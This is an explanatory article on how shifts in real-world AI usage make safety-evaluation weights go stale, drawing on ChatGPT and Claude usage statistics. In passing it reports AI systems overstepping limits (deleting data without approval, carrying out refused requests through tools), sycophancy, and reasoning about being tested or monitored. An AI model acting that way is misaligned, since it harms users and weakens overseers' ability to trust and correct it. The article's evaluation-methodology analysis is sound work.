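# How the Mix of Real-World AI Use Changes Over Time, and How Often Evaluation Weights Need Updating

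## What usage weights are and how they go out of date

A usage weight is the share an evaluator gives to one kind of use of an AI system when averaging test results into a single score. If a fifth of a chatbot's replies help with writing, writing help gets a weight of 0.2. Evaluators use the weights to estimate how often some behaviour, such as inventing a fact or exceeding an instruction, will occur in ordinary use. Developers want that estimate before they release a model, and outside evaluators want it to compare models. The weights come from records of what people did with the system during some past period. Both people's habits and the products change, so a score published today may be based on last year's pattern of use.

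### Why an average needs shares

For many safety tests, evaluators choose hard cases to expose weaknesses rather than trying to match ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

A model's failure rate on hard test prompts can be more than a thousand times its rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports both rates for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time on prompts that had tripped up previous models, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 turns in real ChatGPT traffic (a turn is one reply by the model). The ranking of problems also changed. Disallowed sexual content was less common than violent content on the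 hard prompts, at 6.7%, but eight times as common in real traffic.

Rates also differ between ordinary uses. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. An automated grader flagged sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of these chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

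Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but Anthropic found that relationships had the most sycophantic chats of any domain, and it aimed its retraining there. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance chats, and 25% of those were sycophantic, so they contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 percentage points of the overall 9%, or about a third. Spirituality would have had to make up nearly 8% of the guidance chats to contribute as much.

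For safety, the widest differences may be between chat and agentic use, in which a model takes many steps with tools toward a goal, with little input between them. It might edit files, run programs or send messages. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse an unsafe request in text and still carry it out through a tool. In the worst cases, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

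*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, suggests the same. The two models it tested passed about 46% and 23% of agentic safety tests on average, while the best pass rates in an earlier conversational exercise reached about 99%. I put less weight on this comparison because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

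### The weighted rate

With a rate and a share for each kind of use, the average follows:

R = Σ w_k r_k

Here k indexes the kinds of use, or categories, into which the evaluator has sorted the traffic. The usage weight w_k is the share of traffic that falls into category k during a stated period, so the weights add up to 1. The rate r_k is the frequency of the behaviour within category k. Multiplying each weight by its rate and adding up the results (Σ) gives the weighted rate R, which is the expected frequency of the behaviour in a turn picked at random from all the traffic. Weights and rates must share a unit. If r_k counts occurrences per turn, w_k has to be a share of turns, not of conversations, because conversations vary in length.

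Suppose a system has only two kinds of use, chat and agentic, and agentic use makes up 5% of turns. Suppose also that an unwanted behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns in chat and 400 times per 100,000 in agentic use.

| Kind of use | Weight | Rate per 100,000 turns | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Agentic | 0.05 | 400 | 20.0 |
| All traffic | 1.00 | | 29.5 |

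The weighted rate is 29.5 per 100,000, and about two thirds of the expected occurrences come from the 5% of turns that are not chat. An evaluator who tested only chat would report 10 per 100,000, and one who took the plain average of the two rates would report 205. The non-chat share also has more room to grow proportionally than the chat share, since it could double twice and still be only 20% of turns.

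The rate within a category depends on the model and on the tools and standing instructions it has in that setting. Evaluators can measure this rate by running the model, even before release. A category's weight depends on the users and the product, so someone has to look at the traffic to measure it, because testing the model won't reveal it.

Evaluators can also use weights without ever writing them down. Williams and colleagues draw turns uniformly at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to the user's message. This part is the prefix. A model awaiting release then writes the next reply, and graders check it. Suppose the sample has N turns, of which n_k belong to category k, and the behaviour occurs in m_k of those. The plain average over the sample is

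Σ m_k / N = Σ (n_k / N)(m_k / n_k)

which is the weighted rate again, with n_k / N in the place of w_k. A random sample of old conversations therefore ages just as a written table of weights does. It also gives a weight of zero to whatever the researchers left out. In this case their main ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, traffic through the programming interface and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

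OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6's behaviour separately in chat and in agentic coding. In chat, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked about equal to its predecessor on disallowed content and about 30% less likely to misrepresent finished work. However, when OpenAI's own staff used it for coding, it more often took serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without approval. The forecasts cover different behaviours, so nobody could simply average them, but any overall verdict on the newer model depends on how much weight coding gets.

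Up-to-date weights do not help with very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, puts the limit of its experiments at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. For rarer events, evaluators still need tests that deliberately try to trigger problems.

### Three ways an old estimate fails

Williams and colleagues list several reasons future traffic may differ from past traffic: new applications, world events, new tools and connectors, seasonal habits, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a developer may sample. These differences can make an estimate wrong in three ways.

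The shares can change. If agentic use grew in the invented example while both rates stayed the same, 29.5 would be too low. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) may contain a real example. It tracked signs of disempowerment, roughly cases where reliance on an AI system could displace a person's own judgement, in Claude chats that users had rated. Software development, the largest domain, shrank over the period while domains with more potential for disempowerment grew, which may explain part of the overall rise in those signs. But users may also have started rating different kinds of chats, in which case the sample changed without a matching change in use.

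Within-category drift occurs when the requests in a category change while its share of use holds steady. For example, agentic users might start handing over a dozen tasks in a row instead of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that this could matter a good deal. In one test, GPT-6 Astra worked through an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, while the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed without the user announcing it. Graders flagged the model for overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of samples with ten, and all of the flagged cases were moderate rather than severe. OpenAI designed the test to probe this weakness, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in everyday use. Still, a classification with a single "agentic" category would count the shorter and longer chains as the same use.

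In chat, too, a category's rate is an average over the different requests inside it. In Anthropic's guidance data, the grader labeled 18% of conversations sycophantic when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. If users pushed back more often, the sycophancy rate for guidance would probably rise even if guidance kept the same share of traffic.

A new use may also fit no existing category. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computers, handle recurring work and follow up by email or text message. Under an older set of weights, such a use either gets no weight or is counted in the nearest existing category and assigned that category's rate. Counting the traffic again shows the new use's share, but its rate has to be measured separately. OpenAI had to write new tests for dots, including one in which permissions or the scope of a task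 change partway through. Dots passed that test in 45 of 49 episodes. The underlying model was still GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

### Changes in usage and changes in the model

Suppose that a year later the weighted rate in the invented example is 49 per 100,000. Agentic use may have doubled to 10% of turns while the model behaved as before, or it may have stayed at 5% while a new model misbehaved almost twice as often in agentic work. A developer would respond quite differently to these two changes, but could not tell from the total alone which had happened.

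Researchers can separate a change in the model from a change in usage by holding one of them fixed. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Because the tasks were the same, a change in what people ask for cannot explain the gap. Test awareness might, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% of Sol's. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence of a change in the model, though it doesn't show how often the public would encounter the flagged behaviour.

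Anthropic also kept the conversations fixed when it tested its retraining. It replayed parts of real chats in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. Choosing chats where older models had failed may overstate the improvement. The test measured the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice and didn't measure how many people ask for such advice.

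The reverse experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversation prefixes from when people were using GPT-5.2, and then to prefixes from when they were using GPT-5.4. The model and the replay system were the same both times, so any difference beyond chance comes from the conversations.

Without that control, the cause of a change is harder to identify. OpenAI found more "metagaming", or reasoning about how a model will be graded or monitored, in its replayed coding traffic than it had found when it assessed GPT-5.6. It attributed the rise to a shift in the conversations. That inference is strong if the same model answered both sets of conversations, but much weaker if the model also changed.

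The two kinds of change often happen together. People bring new requests to a model that can do more, so a release can change the weights as well as the rates. Developers also adjust models that are already in use. Williams and colleagues saw misbehaviour rates vary from week to week within a single deployment, but OpenAI was updating the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation cannot all be attributed to users.

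Evaluators should decide when to re-estimate usage weights based on how much the changes affect the weighted rate, not only on how fast the weights change. Shares of usage can move quickly between uses with similar rates and barely affect the weighted rate, while a slow shift toward a use with a very high rate can make an old estimate badly wrong.

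## How the usage mix is measured

Records of what people do with AI systems are private, so most published figures come from the companies that hold them. Two developers publish such figures regularly. Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring report on what people ask Claude to do, and OpenAI's Signals is a set of monthly statistics about ChatGPT. Both companies follow much the same steps to turn conversations into shares, and a different choice at any step can change an evaluator's weights.

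### From logs to shares

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in most detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training, gave an age under 18 or had not logged in. The table they sampled from held a varying fraction of all traffic, so they reweighted the sample to match daily message totals. Because they picked one message per conversation, a conversation of forty messages counts the same as a conversation of two on the same day, so within any one day their "shares of messages" seem closer to shares of conversations.

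Next, an internal tool removed identifying details from the text. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring or computer programming, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. Its input also included the ten preceding messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear without context. No researcher read any of these messages. To check the labels, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations.

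Even with a good classifier, the measured share of a rare use can be far off. Suppose 1% of messages belong to a category, and the classifier recognises 90% of those but also puts 1% of all other messages there by mistake. The measured share is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1.9%, nearly twice the true one. An evaluator who needs weights for rare but risky uses therefore needs the classifier's error rates for those categories as well as its overall accuracy.

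The last step is to add up the labels and hide any group small enough to identify someone. When Chatterji and colleagues broke results down by occupation, they could not see figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. For the first version of Signals, with data up to December 2025, OpenAI merged rare work activities into an "other" group. It also added random noise to every count to limit how much anyone could learn about a single message from the published figures. The noise is about the same size for all counts, so it distorts small categories proportionally more.

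OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month for that version, enough to estimate the main shares precisely. Sampling error on a 5% share would rarely exceed about 0.14 percentage points. A breakdown by topic within one US state uses far fewer messages, so it is less precise.

Anthropic sorts conversations into much finer categories. For its November 2025 sample, Anthropic (2026) matched anonymised transcripts to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and found more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, its chat product. Anthropic also had Claude answer questions about each transcript, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal.

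These categories suit economists better than safety evaluators. The most common task, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of the traffic through the API, the programming interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products. Within this task, the model might explain a pasted error message or edit a company's code as an agent, and it could misbehave at very different rates in the two cases. Evaluators who use such a list should split each category by surface (the product through which people reach the model) and by whether the model used tools.

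### Who each source leaves out

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out Codex and the accounts that businesses, universities and other institutions manage. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. An evaluator who based weights on this data would miss most agentic coding, where OpenAI found GPT-5.6 taking more unauthorised actions than its predecessor.

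OpenAI fills part of the gap with separate figures on its business customers. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that these customers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at these companies, while coding and the operation of systems and agents made up nearly 75% of agentic messages. To combine the individual and business figures into one set of weights, an evaluator would also need each group's share of all traffic, counted in the same unit.

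The Economic Index includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. However, Anthropic counts only API traffic that goes through its own service, so the index leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud.

OpenRouter passes requests on to hundreds of models from different developers, so its records cover use that no single developer's logs would show. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens. These include the time, the model, the number of tokens and similar metadata, but no text, so the study's topic data came from labels that OpenRouter gave to about 0.25% of prompts. All of those prompts were from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

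The classifier was given at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In agentic use, those characters may well be a tool's standing instructions rather than the user's request. OpenRouter's records also exclude use of ChatGPT and Claude through the developers' own apps. The size of the dataset, 100 trillion tokens, therefore doesn't indicate how accurate the topic shares are or how well they would apply to other products.

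Outside researchers can read actual conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users talked to OpenAI's models through a third party's chatbot and agreed to share their conversations publicly. The collection leaves out people who would not want strangers reading their chats, and it predates Codex, which OpenAI first released in April 2025. But anyone can relabel the conversations, so they are useful for checking classifiers. Chatterji and colleagues used them to check theirs.

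### Sessions, replies and tokens

A share also depends on what is counted. Suppose there are 1,000 chats that use 2,000 tokens each and 50 agent sessions that use 400,000 tokens each. Each chat and each agent session contains five replies. The chats involve 200 tool actions in total, such as web searches, while each agent session involves 100.

| Unit | Chat | Agentic | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
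| Sessions | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Replies | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| Tool actions | 200 | 5,000 | 96% |
| Tokens | 2 million | 20 million | 91% |

All four shares are correct, but the rates in the earlier example (10 per 100,000 replies in chat and 400 in agentic use) are per reply, so only the reply shares can be used to weight them. The reply shares give a weighted rate of about 29 per 100,000 replies. The token shares would give about 365, which does not correspond to any actual frequency.

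An evaluator could convert the rates to tokens as well. The number of incidents would still be right, but agentic use would look five times safer than chat per token, even though it is forty times riskier per reply. In this example, an agentic reply uses 80,000 tokens and a chat reply uses 400, so the behaviour occurs 0.05 times per million tokens in agentic use and 0.25 times per million in chat.

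Real data show similar gaps between the share of users and the share of tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in June 2026 fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens. In organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

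The measured mix also depends on how usage is averaged. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, Codex accounts for more than 85% of output tokens for the average OpenAI worker, but for 99.8% of all the tokens its staff generate, because Codex users tend to generate more. Studies also count tokens differently. Johnston and colleagues counted only output, whereas Aubakirova and colleagues included input, which can be far larger in agentic work because an agent keeps rereading files and its own earlier steps.

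An evaluator can't simply treat one product as agentic and another as chat, because their uses overlap too much. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool in the week before 11 June 2026. Tool use is only a rough sign of agentic use, since a single web search counts.

Counting users' messages has a different problem, because similar work can take more messages in one product than in another. Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, its agent for work other than coding. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single user prompt. A count of user messages would therefore give a typical post or article 13 times as much weight in chat or Cowork as in Claude Code.

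The best unit of measurement depends on the behaviour. Replies work well for invented facts or disallowed content, since the model could produce either in any reply. For misrepresentation of finished work, the unit is the whole task, however many replies it took.

Each action an AI agent takes could cause a harm such as an unauthorised deletion, so it makes sense to measure these harms per action. But users care whether their task goes wrong, which also depends on how many actions the task takes. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the actions are independent, then as tasks grow from 100 actions to 200, the chance that a task includes a harmful action rises from about 1% to about 2%, while the rate per action stays the same. For agentic work, evaluators should probably report both the rate per action and the rate per task.

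Tokens are a good unit for measuring cost, but they work poorly for most behaviours because a wordier model would change the evaluation weights even if people used it in the same way.

### When the measurement changes

Shares can also move because the measurement method has changed. A new classifier, a new list of categories or a newly included surface can produce this apparent drift, which in a published series looks just like a change in use.

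The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index illustrates the difficulty of measuring the usage mix. Earlier editions each drew on about a week of traffic. The data Anthropic released in January covered 13–20 November 2025, and the March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered 5–12 February. By June, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, because more and more sessions consisted of long agentic tasks. It began sampling some conversations every day and reported chat and Cowork together. It also added a classifier that sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what they produce, such as an explanation, a document or an app.

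All of this probably makes the newer figures better, but it makes them harder to compare with the older ones. In the February sample, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal. In the June edition, the personal share for chat and Cowork was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or about 39% assuming equal use every day.

Personal use may have fallen, but people probably use Cowork for work more than they do chat, so including it would lower the personal share even if use of chat didn't change. If Cowork made up a tenth of the pooled conversations and 10% of its sessions were personal, a constant 42% personal share in chat would become a pooled share of 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 10 = 38.8%. Including Cowork would then explain the entire drop.

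A product's design can have a similar effect. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a distinct task. If an update made Claude Code split jobs more finely, coding would take up a larger share of API records even if programmers asked for the same work.

People can also move to products or interfaces outside the sample. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this as one reason technical help has shrunk as a share of ChatGPT use, since programmers may have switched to coding agents and the API. The change would then be real for weights that describe ChatGPT alone, but anyone who treated ChatGPT as representative of all use of OpenAI's models would wrongly conclude that people were programming less with AI.

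Researchers can guard against false shifts in the measured mix by keeping coverage constant, even if that makes it narrower. People could use ChatGPT without logging in from April 2024, but these logged-out messages entered the researchers' dataset only in March 2025. Chatterji and colleagues excluded all of them so that the mix would not appear to jump that month. Similarly, Aubakirova and colleagues analysed topics only from May 2025, when OpenRouter's tags became consistent. Keeping the classifier's instructions fixed also helps, as OpenAI did when it reused the 2025 study's prompts for the first version of Signals. However, a newer model might still produce different labels from the same prompt.

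A developer cannot hold everything constant once the old method no longer fits the use, which was Anthropic's situation with chat transcripts. It can, however, label one period's traffic with both the old and the new method. Let A_old and A_new be the share of agentic use in an earlier period under each method, and B_new the share in a later period under the new one. The change that appears in the published series is

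B_new − A_old = (B_new − A_new) + (A_new − A_old)

Real drift is the change in the usage mix between two periods measured with the same method, B_new − A_new. Changing the method can also change the measured mix even when the traffic is the same, and A_new − A_old measures this apparent drift.

Suppose agentic use was 5% of turns in January under the old method and 9% in June under the new one. When the developer relabels the January traffic with the new method, every agentic turn stays agentic, and 3% of the turns previously labeled chat become agentic. The January share under the new method is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.85%. Of the four-point rise, 2.85 points come from the new method and 1.15 from a change in use.

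The overlap does not have to be large. With 10,000 relabelled turns, the developer could estimate the 3% to within about a third of a percentage point. If possible, it should also label the June traffic with the old method, because the two methods may disagree more about newer uses than older ones.

The evaluator also has to remeasure the rates. Relabelling January's traffic doesn't change what the model did, so the true weighted rate is still 29.5 per 100,000. But an evaluator who raised the agentic weight to 7.85% and kept the old agentic rate of 400 would report 40.6, more than a third too high. The relabelled turns came from chat. If those turns have the same rate as the rest of chat, 10, the rate for the enlarged agentic category falls to about 258, and the weighted rate is again 29.5.

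If a developer no longer has its old logs, perhaps because its privacy policy required it to delete them, a fixed public collection can partly replace them. Chatterji and colleagues labelled 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results, so a developer could run a new classifier on the same messages and measure how much its labels differ. WildChat consists of chats, however, so this comparison would reveal little about agentic sessions, where developers are most likely to need new categories.

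## Changes in who uses AI and in what each user asks for

Even when a developer measures usage the same way every month, the usage mix can drift because new users ask for different things than existing users do, or because existing users change what they ask for. The distinction matters because adjusting old weights for a change in the user base doesn't correct for changes in what existing users ask for.

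Call everyone in the earlier period an existing user. Let H_0 be the share of existing users' turns that fall into some category in the earlier period, and H_1 the same share later. Newcomers send a share n of all turns in the later period, and a share N of their turns falls into the category. The change in the category's weight is then

w_1 − w_0 = (H_1 − H_0) + n (N − H_1)

Here H_1 − H_0 is the change in existing users' habits, and n (N − H_1) is the effect of the newcomers. The two can cancel. In the running example, agentic use made up 5% of turns. Suppose it rises to 8% of existing users' turns, while newcomers, who use agents for only 2% of theirs, come to send half of all turns. The overall share is still 5%, and the weighted rate is still 29.5 per 100,000. If the newcomers later pick up the existing users' habits, the agentic share will rise toward 8% and the weighted rate toward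 41.2, an increase that could not have been predicted from the overall share alone.

### Less work and less writing on ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the mix of AI use shifts because of changes in who uses AI and in what each user asks for. They found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Both figures are averages for the week ending 26 June, so seasonal habits probably explain little of the difference.

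Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled, from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. If the rate of misbehaviour in work messages had stayed constant, the number of incidents in them would also have more than tripled, even though their weight fell. A developer who wants to know how many incidents to expect therefore needs the volume of messages as well as the weights.

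The topics also changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming and mathematics, fell from 12% to about 5%, apparently partly because coding moved to other tools. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, which is advice tailored to the user, such as a personal training plan, stayed at about 29%.

These shifts could affect a safety score because the newer mix probably gives the model more opportunities to invent facts. About two thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify the user's own text, whereas answering a request for information requires the model to supply facts.

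Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by intent. In July 2024 users were about as likely to ask for information or advice as to have ChatGPT do a task, and just under 8% of messages only expressed a view or feeling. By late June 2025, 51.6% of messages were asking, 34.6% doing and 13.8% expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to request a task at work as outside work. That is the main finding behind its title, but it compares two settings and doesn't show a shift over time from asking to doing.

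OpenAI's latest Signals release, published on 26 October 2026, adds data through September. Rijo (2026) reviewed its 24 spreadsheets in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total over the whole period. The table below shows how each topic's share changed. The share for seeking information comes from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, and the last row is 100% minus the other rows.

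| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | +3.5 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | 7.6% | 16.9% | +9.3 |

In a little over two years, about 22 points of the total weight moved between topics. Writing's share fell by about 0.8 points a month until June 2025, when it was 25.7%, and by about 0.3 points a month after that. So, at least for writing, weights from mid-2025 have gone out of date more slowly than weights from mid-2024 did.

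The two series give different figures for the same period, although both use the same classifier prompts. Search Engine Journal points out that the mid-2025 share for seeking information was 24% in the earlier study but is 18.3% in Signals. Combining the series could reverse a conclusion. An evaluator who compared the study's non-work share for June 2025 (73%) with the Signals share for September 2026 (67.8%) would think that ChatGPT use was shifting toward work, but within Signals the non-work share rose by 19 points.

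OpenAI has not explained the gap. The study samples one message per conversation, which gives quick lookups more weight and may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because for July 2024 Signals has a higher share for seeking information than the study does. Each Signals release so far has revised earlier months, so evaluators comparing two months should take both figures from the same release.

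### Newcomers or new habits

To find out why the share of work messages had fallen, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users into cohorts by when they first used ChatGPT. Later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the non-work share also rose within every cohort. Among people who had started by June 2024, it stayed very close to the share for all users. The researchers concluded that the work share fell mainly because of changes within cohorts.

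Non-work use rose by 20 points, from 53% to 73% of messages. Invented figures for each group show how the formula divides that rise. If existing users had gone from 53% to 70%, and newcomers sending 60% of messages were at 75%, the total would be 73%. Existing users' changed habits would then account for 17 of the 20 points and newcomers for 3. For newcomers to explain most of the actual rise, existing users' non-work share would have had to stay well below the overall share, and it did not.

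The researchers think people's habits may have changed because the models improved and because users slowly discovered new uses for what the models could already do. Messages per active user grew in every cohort, which fits both explanations. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that workers can come to use AI regularly for tasks outside their occupation.

A change within a cohort is still weaker evidence that needs have changed than a change within a person. If an employer buys company accounts that are outside the sample, its staff may move their work questions to those accounts and keep asking personal questions on their own. Their cohort would then look less interested in work even though nobody's needs had changed. It would also look less interested if the members who mostly chat started sending more messages than the members who mostly work.

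### Why correcting for demographics is not enough

Updating old evaluation weights using only a new breakdown of users by age or gender would have failed on ChatGPT, and would have moved the weights for some categories in the wrong direction. This method changes the size of each group but keeps the group's old mix of requests, which works if people within each group keep asking for the same things.

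According to Rijo, the share of messages from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. In the earlier study, work made up about 23% of messages from users under 26, 16% from those aged 66 and over, and a larger share from the ages in between. The ageing of the user base should therefore have raised the work share, by about one point if people between 25 and 64 sent 40% of their messages for work. Instead, the work share fell by 19 points, and Chatterji and colleagues had already found it falling among users of all ages.

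Gender gives a similar result. OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender, so the researchers use first names as a rough guide. People with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages at the start of the Signals series and 51.8% at the end. They are more likely than others to ask for help with writing, so their growing share should have raised writing's share of messages, but writing's share fell by more than a third.

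For technical help, the correction at least goes in the right direction, since people with typically masculine names ask for it more. But even if they had sent every one of those requests, their smaller share of messages would have lowered technical help only from 13.5% to about 11.3%, and it actually fell to 4.6%.

Subscription plan may be more useful to correct for than age or gender, because work use differs so much between plans. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that about three quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work in September 2026, compared with 57.6% on Go. An evaluator would still have to remeasure the mix within each plan, since habits can change there too.

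New groups of users still matter, sometimes in ways that topic shares don't reflect. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that user numbers had grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. If a model follows its safety training less reliably in some of those languages, this shift could raise its rate of misbehaviour even if topic shares stayed the same.

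OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people over 35 gained share in the first quarter, though those under 35 still sent more messages. According to OpenAI, the over-35 share in the second quarter was about five percentage points higher than a year earlier, and more than ten points higher in France and Czechia. Requests also differ by country. Multimedia made up 7.8% of messages worldwide that quarter but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, so global weights would poorly fit a product used mostly in either country.

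### What happens after people sign up

OpenAI also found that six months after signing up for ChatGPT, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It drew a 0.1% sample of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, followed them to the end of May, and sorted their messages into 53 categories. The six-month figures cover only people who joined in the first few weeks of the sign-up period, before about December, because later users had not reached six months by the end of May.

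Because established users send more messages, a wave of new users at first changes message-based weights less than their share of users would suggest. For example, if half of a product's users are new and the other half send 1.5 times as many messages each, the new users account for 40% of messages. However, if OpenAI's average excludes people who quit, part of the 50% rise could come from lighter users leaving rather than from individuals sending more messages.

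The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence of new habits than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind a person had ever tried, and that total can grow even if habits stay the same. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT for the same three kinds of task every month and has a 10% chance each month of trying each of ten others. After one month, this person will have tried 4 kinds on average. After six months, the average will be 3 + 10 × (1 − 0.9^6) ≈ 7.7, nearly twice as many. An evaluator would learn more from the number of kinds of task each person does per month, or from the share of messages that go to each kind.

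### Claude's wider mix

Use of Claude's chat product has also become more varied. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. It would be rash to extrapolate from this decline, because the share had earlier risen from 21% in January 2025, as shown in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

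ChatGPT's work use has also become less concentrated. Search Engine Journal reports that, across 74 countries, the average share of work messages in the ten most common work activities fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

When use is spread more evenly across tasks, tests of the most common tasks cover less of what people do. On Claude.ai, though, nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, so the existing categories still covered them and mainly the weights needed to change.

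Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations over the same three months, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average value of the tasks, measured by the hourly wages of American workers who do them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Anthropic attributes this mostly to more simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to coding moving out of chat.

The rise in personal use has several overlapping causes. Many students were on holiday when the February sample was taken. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that coursework fell by 12 points in countries on a break and by 5 where schools were in session. Because shares add up to 100%, a smaller share for coursework means a larger share for everything else. If personal and work use had stayed in the same ratio as in November, the drop in coursework alone would have raised personal use to about 38%, which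 accounts for 3 of the 7 points.

New users probably explain some of the rest. Sign-ups picked up from around February, and Anthropic was advertising at the Super Bowl. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. But newcomers can have only a limited effect, because moving half of all conversations from year-old accounts to brand-new ones would raise the personal share by only 3 points.

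Anthropic compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and their prompts took more education to understand. They were also 8.7 points less likely to just give Claude an instruction, according to The Decoder, and more likely to work through several versions with it. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users asked for haikus and help with party food.

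Experienced users also got better results. Claude rated their conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often than those of less experienced users, and about 3 points more often when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. An increase in new users could therefore cause within-category drift, lowering the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

Longer-standing Claude users probably do more serious work than newer ones because different kinds of people joined at different times. Early adopters were highly technical and the most recent users bring lower-wage tasks, according to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's index, as summarised in Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. It is less likely that people move from personal questions to serious work as they learn to use Claude, since the opposite happened within ChatGPT's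 cohorts.

No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of experience from the effect of joining early in a single week's data, because everyone with a year of experience joined a year ago. Anthropic's controls for task, model and country rule out only the simpler explanations. Repeated samples of the same accounts would show whether individuals change, but the models would also improve in the meantime, so some of the change that seemed to come from experience could be a response to better models.

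### People who leave

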